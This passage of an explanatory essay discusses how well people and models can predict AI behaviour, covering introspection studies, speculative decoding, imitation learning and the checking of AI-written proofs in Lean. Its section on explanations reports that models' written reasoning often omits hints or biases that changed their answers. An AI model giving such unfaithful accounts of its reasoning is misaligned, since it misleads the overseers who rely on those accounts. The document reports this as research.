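### Models that predict themselves and each other

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked models questions about hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of their reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained one model to answer such questions about itself and a second model to answer them about the first, using the same records of the first model's behaviour for both. If self-knowledge came only from those records, the two models should have done equally well.

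The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 predicted its own behaviour correctly about half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly about a third of the time. Here too, being more capable did not give an agent a complete model of a weaker one. Llama may have had the same advantage as a programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue, because it could work out its reply internally and then read off the second letter. The advantage disappeared in harder tasks with longer replies, which a model can't work out in one step.

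Later work has cast doubt on how general this ability is. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, and measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They found no sign of this. Unlike Binder's group, though, they had not trained the models to predict themselves. The two results are compatible if models can learn to predict their own short replies, but their answers to questions about themselves don't otherwise depend on access to their own workings.

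A weaker model can predict a stronger one well when predicting only one word at a time. Speculative decoding uses this to make large models faster. A small model guesses the next few tokens (words or parts of words), and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than producing them one by one. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and the method guarantees no loss in text quality.

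Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias (2023) measured how often a small model predicted a large one's next token when translating from English to German. The small model had less than a hundredth of the large one's parameters. When the large model always chose its most probable token, the small one predicted it correctly about 75 per cent of the time. That is far better than a one-ply chess program does at predicting a 15-ply one. Much of any sentence is easy to predict, like a recapture in chess, and the small model fails more often where the large one has learned something the small one hasn't. Errors accumulate over successive tokens, as they do over several chess moves. If they were independent, the small model would predict ten tokens in a row correctly only about 6 per cent of the time.

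### Do a model's explanations help?

An observer can also ask the model to explain itself. The explanation helps with prediction if the observer can work out from it what the model will do in a different case. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. An observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and found that the explanations people considered most convincing were not the ones that best helped them predict the model.

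A model's explanation can also leave out what determined its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone who believed those explanations would expect a model to give the same answer after the options were reordered, and would often be wrong.

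Newer models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer are only partly better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. An observer should learn more from the written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them, because the model then has to use them.

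### Why an imitator can do worse than its model

Developers sometimes train a program to predict what an expert would do and then let it act on its predictions, as a chess player might make the moves they predict a grandmaster would make. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which such a program can perform worse than the expert, even if it has learned everything it could from its data.

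One reason a program trained to imitate an expert may do worse than the expert is that the expert may have had information the program lacks. For example, suppose a trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so always makes money. A program trained on records of the trades, but not on the trader's information, learns only that the trader buys half the time and sells half the time. When it trades by itself, it can only buy or sell at random, so it loses as often as it wins.

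The program also mispredicts the results of its own trades. In all its data, buying was followed by a profit, because the trader bought only when the price was about to rise. So when the program buys at random, it still predicts a profit, treating its own guess as evidence that someone knew the price would rise. Language models can make the same mistake. A model that can't identify the author of a research paper may guess "Maxwell" and then continue as if Maxwell were known to have written it, because the people who wrote its training text usually named an author only when they knew who it was.

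The other problem can arise without any hidden information. Douglas and colleagues imagine a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds.

Suppose a program learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, as do half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of all winners began with a heart. A program that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, and will win 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games. It always wins after starting with a diamond, since every winner who began that way played two more diamonds, but it chooses its first card as if the rest would be played at random.

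Training a larger program on more of the same games wouldn't help, because its predictions about those players are already correct. Douglas and colleagues prove that training the program repeatedly on its own successful games does help. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Rounds of training on its own games | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
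| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |

Seeing its own results would also help the trading program, because it would learn that its trades lose half the time. It would stop expecting a profit, but it still wouldn't know which way the price would move. Neither case contradicts the argument behind Vinge's Principle. The trading program can't predict what the trader will do on a given day, and the card players included no expert for a program to copy.

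### Checking mathematics that nobody could have predicted

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Anyone who could have predicted the arguments in them could have solved the problems. People may not even have predicted all the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself.

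Factoring 8,051 is harder than checking the factors. Similarly, finding a proof is harder than checking it if the proof is written in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, starts from basic axioms and rejects any step that doesn't follow.

But only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.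 All ten solutions in an earlier, much smaller release in August came with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

For the rest, readers have to rely on human reviewers, and there are few of them for several hundred papers. One mathematician described some of the texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's own advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the withdrawals.

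Lean's kernel checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but types "at most 2" by mistake. Lean will accept a proof that pairs every prime with itself. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important.

The code may also prove the right statement in a different way from the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for the flow of fluids. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are reading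 a different argument from the one the computer checked.

The kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert on formal proofs, published what appeared to be an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar then discovered that the same method could make Lean accept any false statement. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug the day they learned of it. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a proof that passes all of them is unlikely to depend on a mistake in one.

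More recent proofs depend entirely on such checks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

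Reports differ on whether outsiders have checked the statement of the theorem as well as the steps of the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found nobody outside the team who had reported doing so. But according to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma*, Lean's community reported on 21 November that the theorem in the code matched the standard form of the hypothesis. The community's declaration of confidence would make little sense otherwise. If the proof is right, it also proves one of the October results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, even if that manuscript's argument is unsound.

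Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand the parts of the proof that Claude worked out. He can be almost certain that the theorem is true without being able to explain why, much as the colour-blind man can be almost certain that the two balls differ.

Where there is no Lean proof to check, outsiders must again rely on trust. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It has not published the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

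A mathematician who checks one proof also learns little about what the model will be able to prove next. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results the company considered significant. Sutherland wants it to also release the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, a mathematician can't tell whether a new problem resembles those the model solved or the much larger number it didn't.
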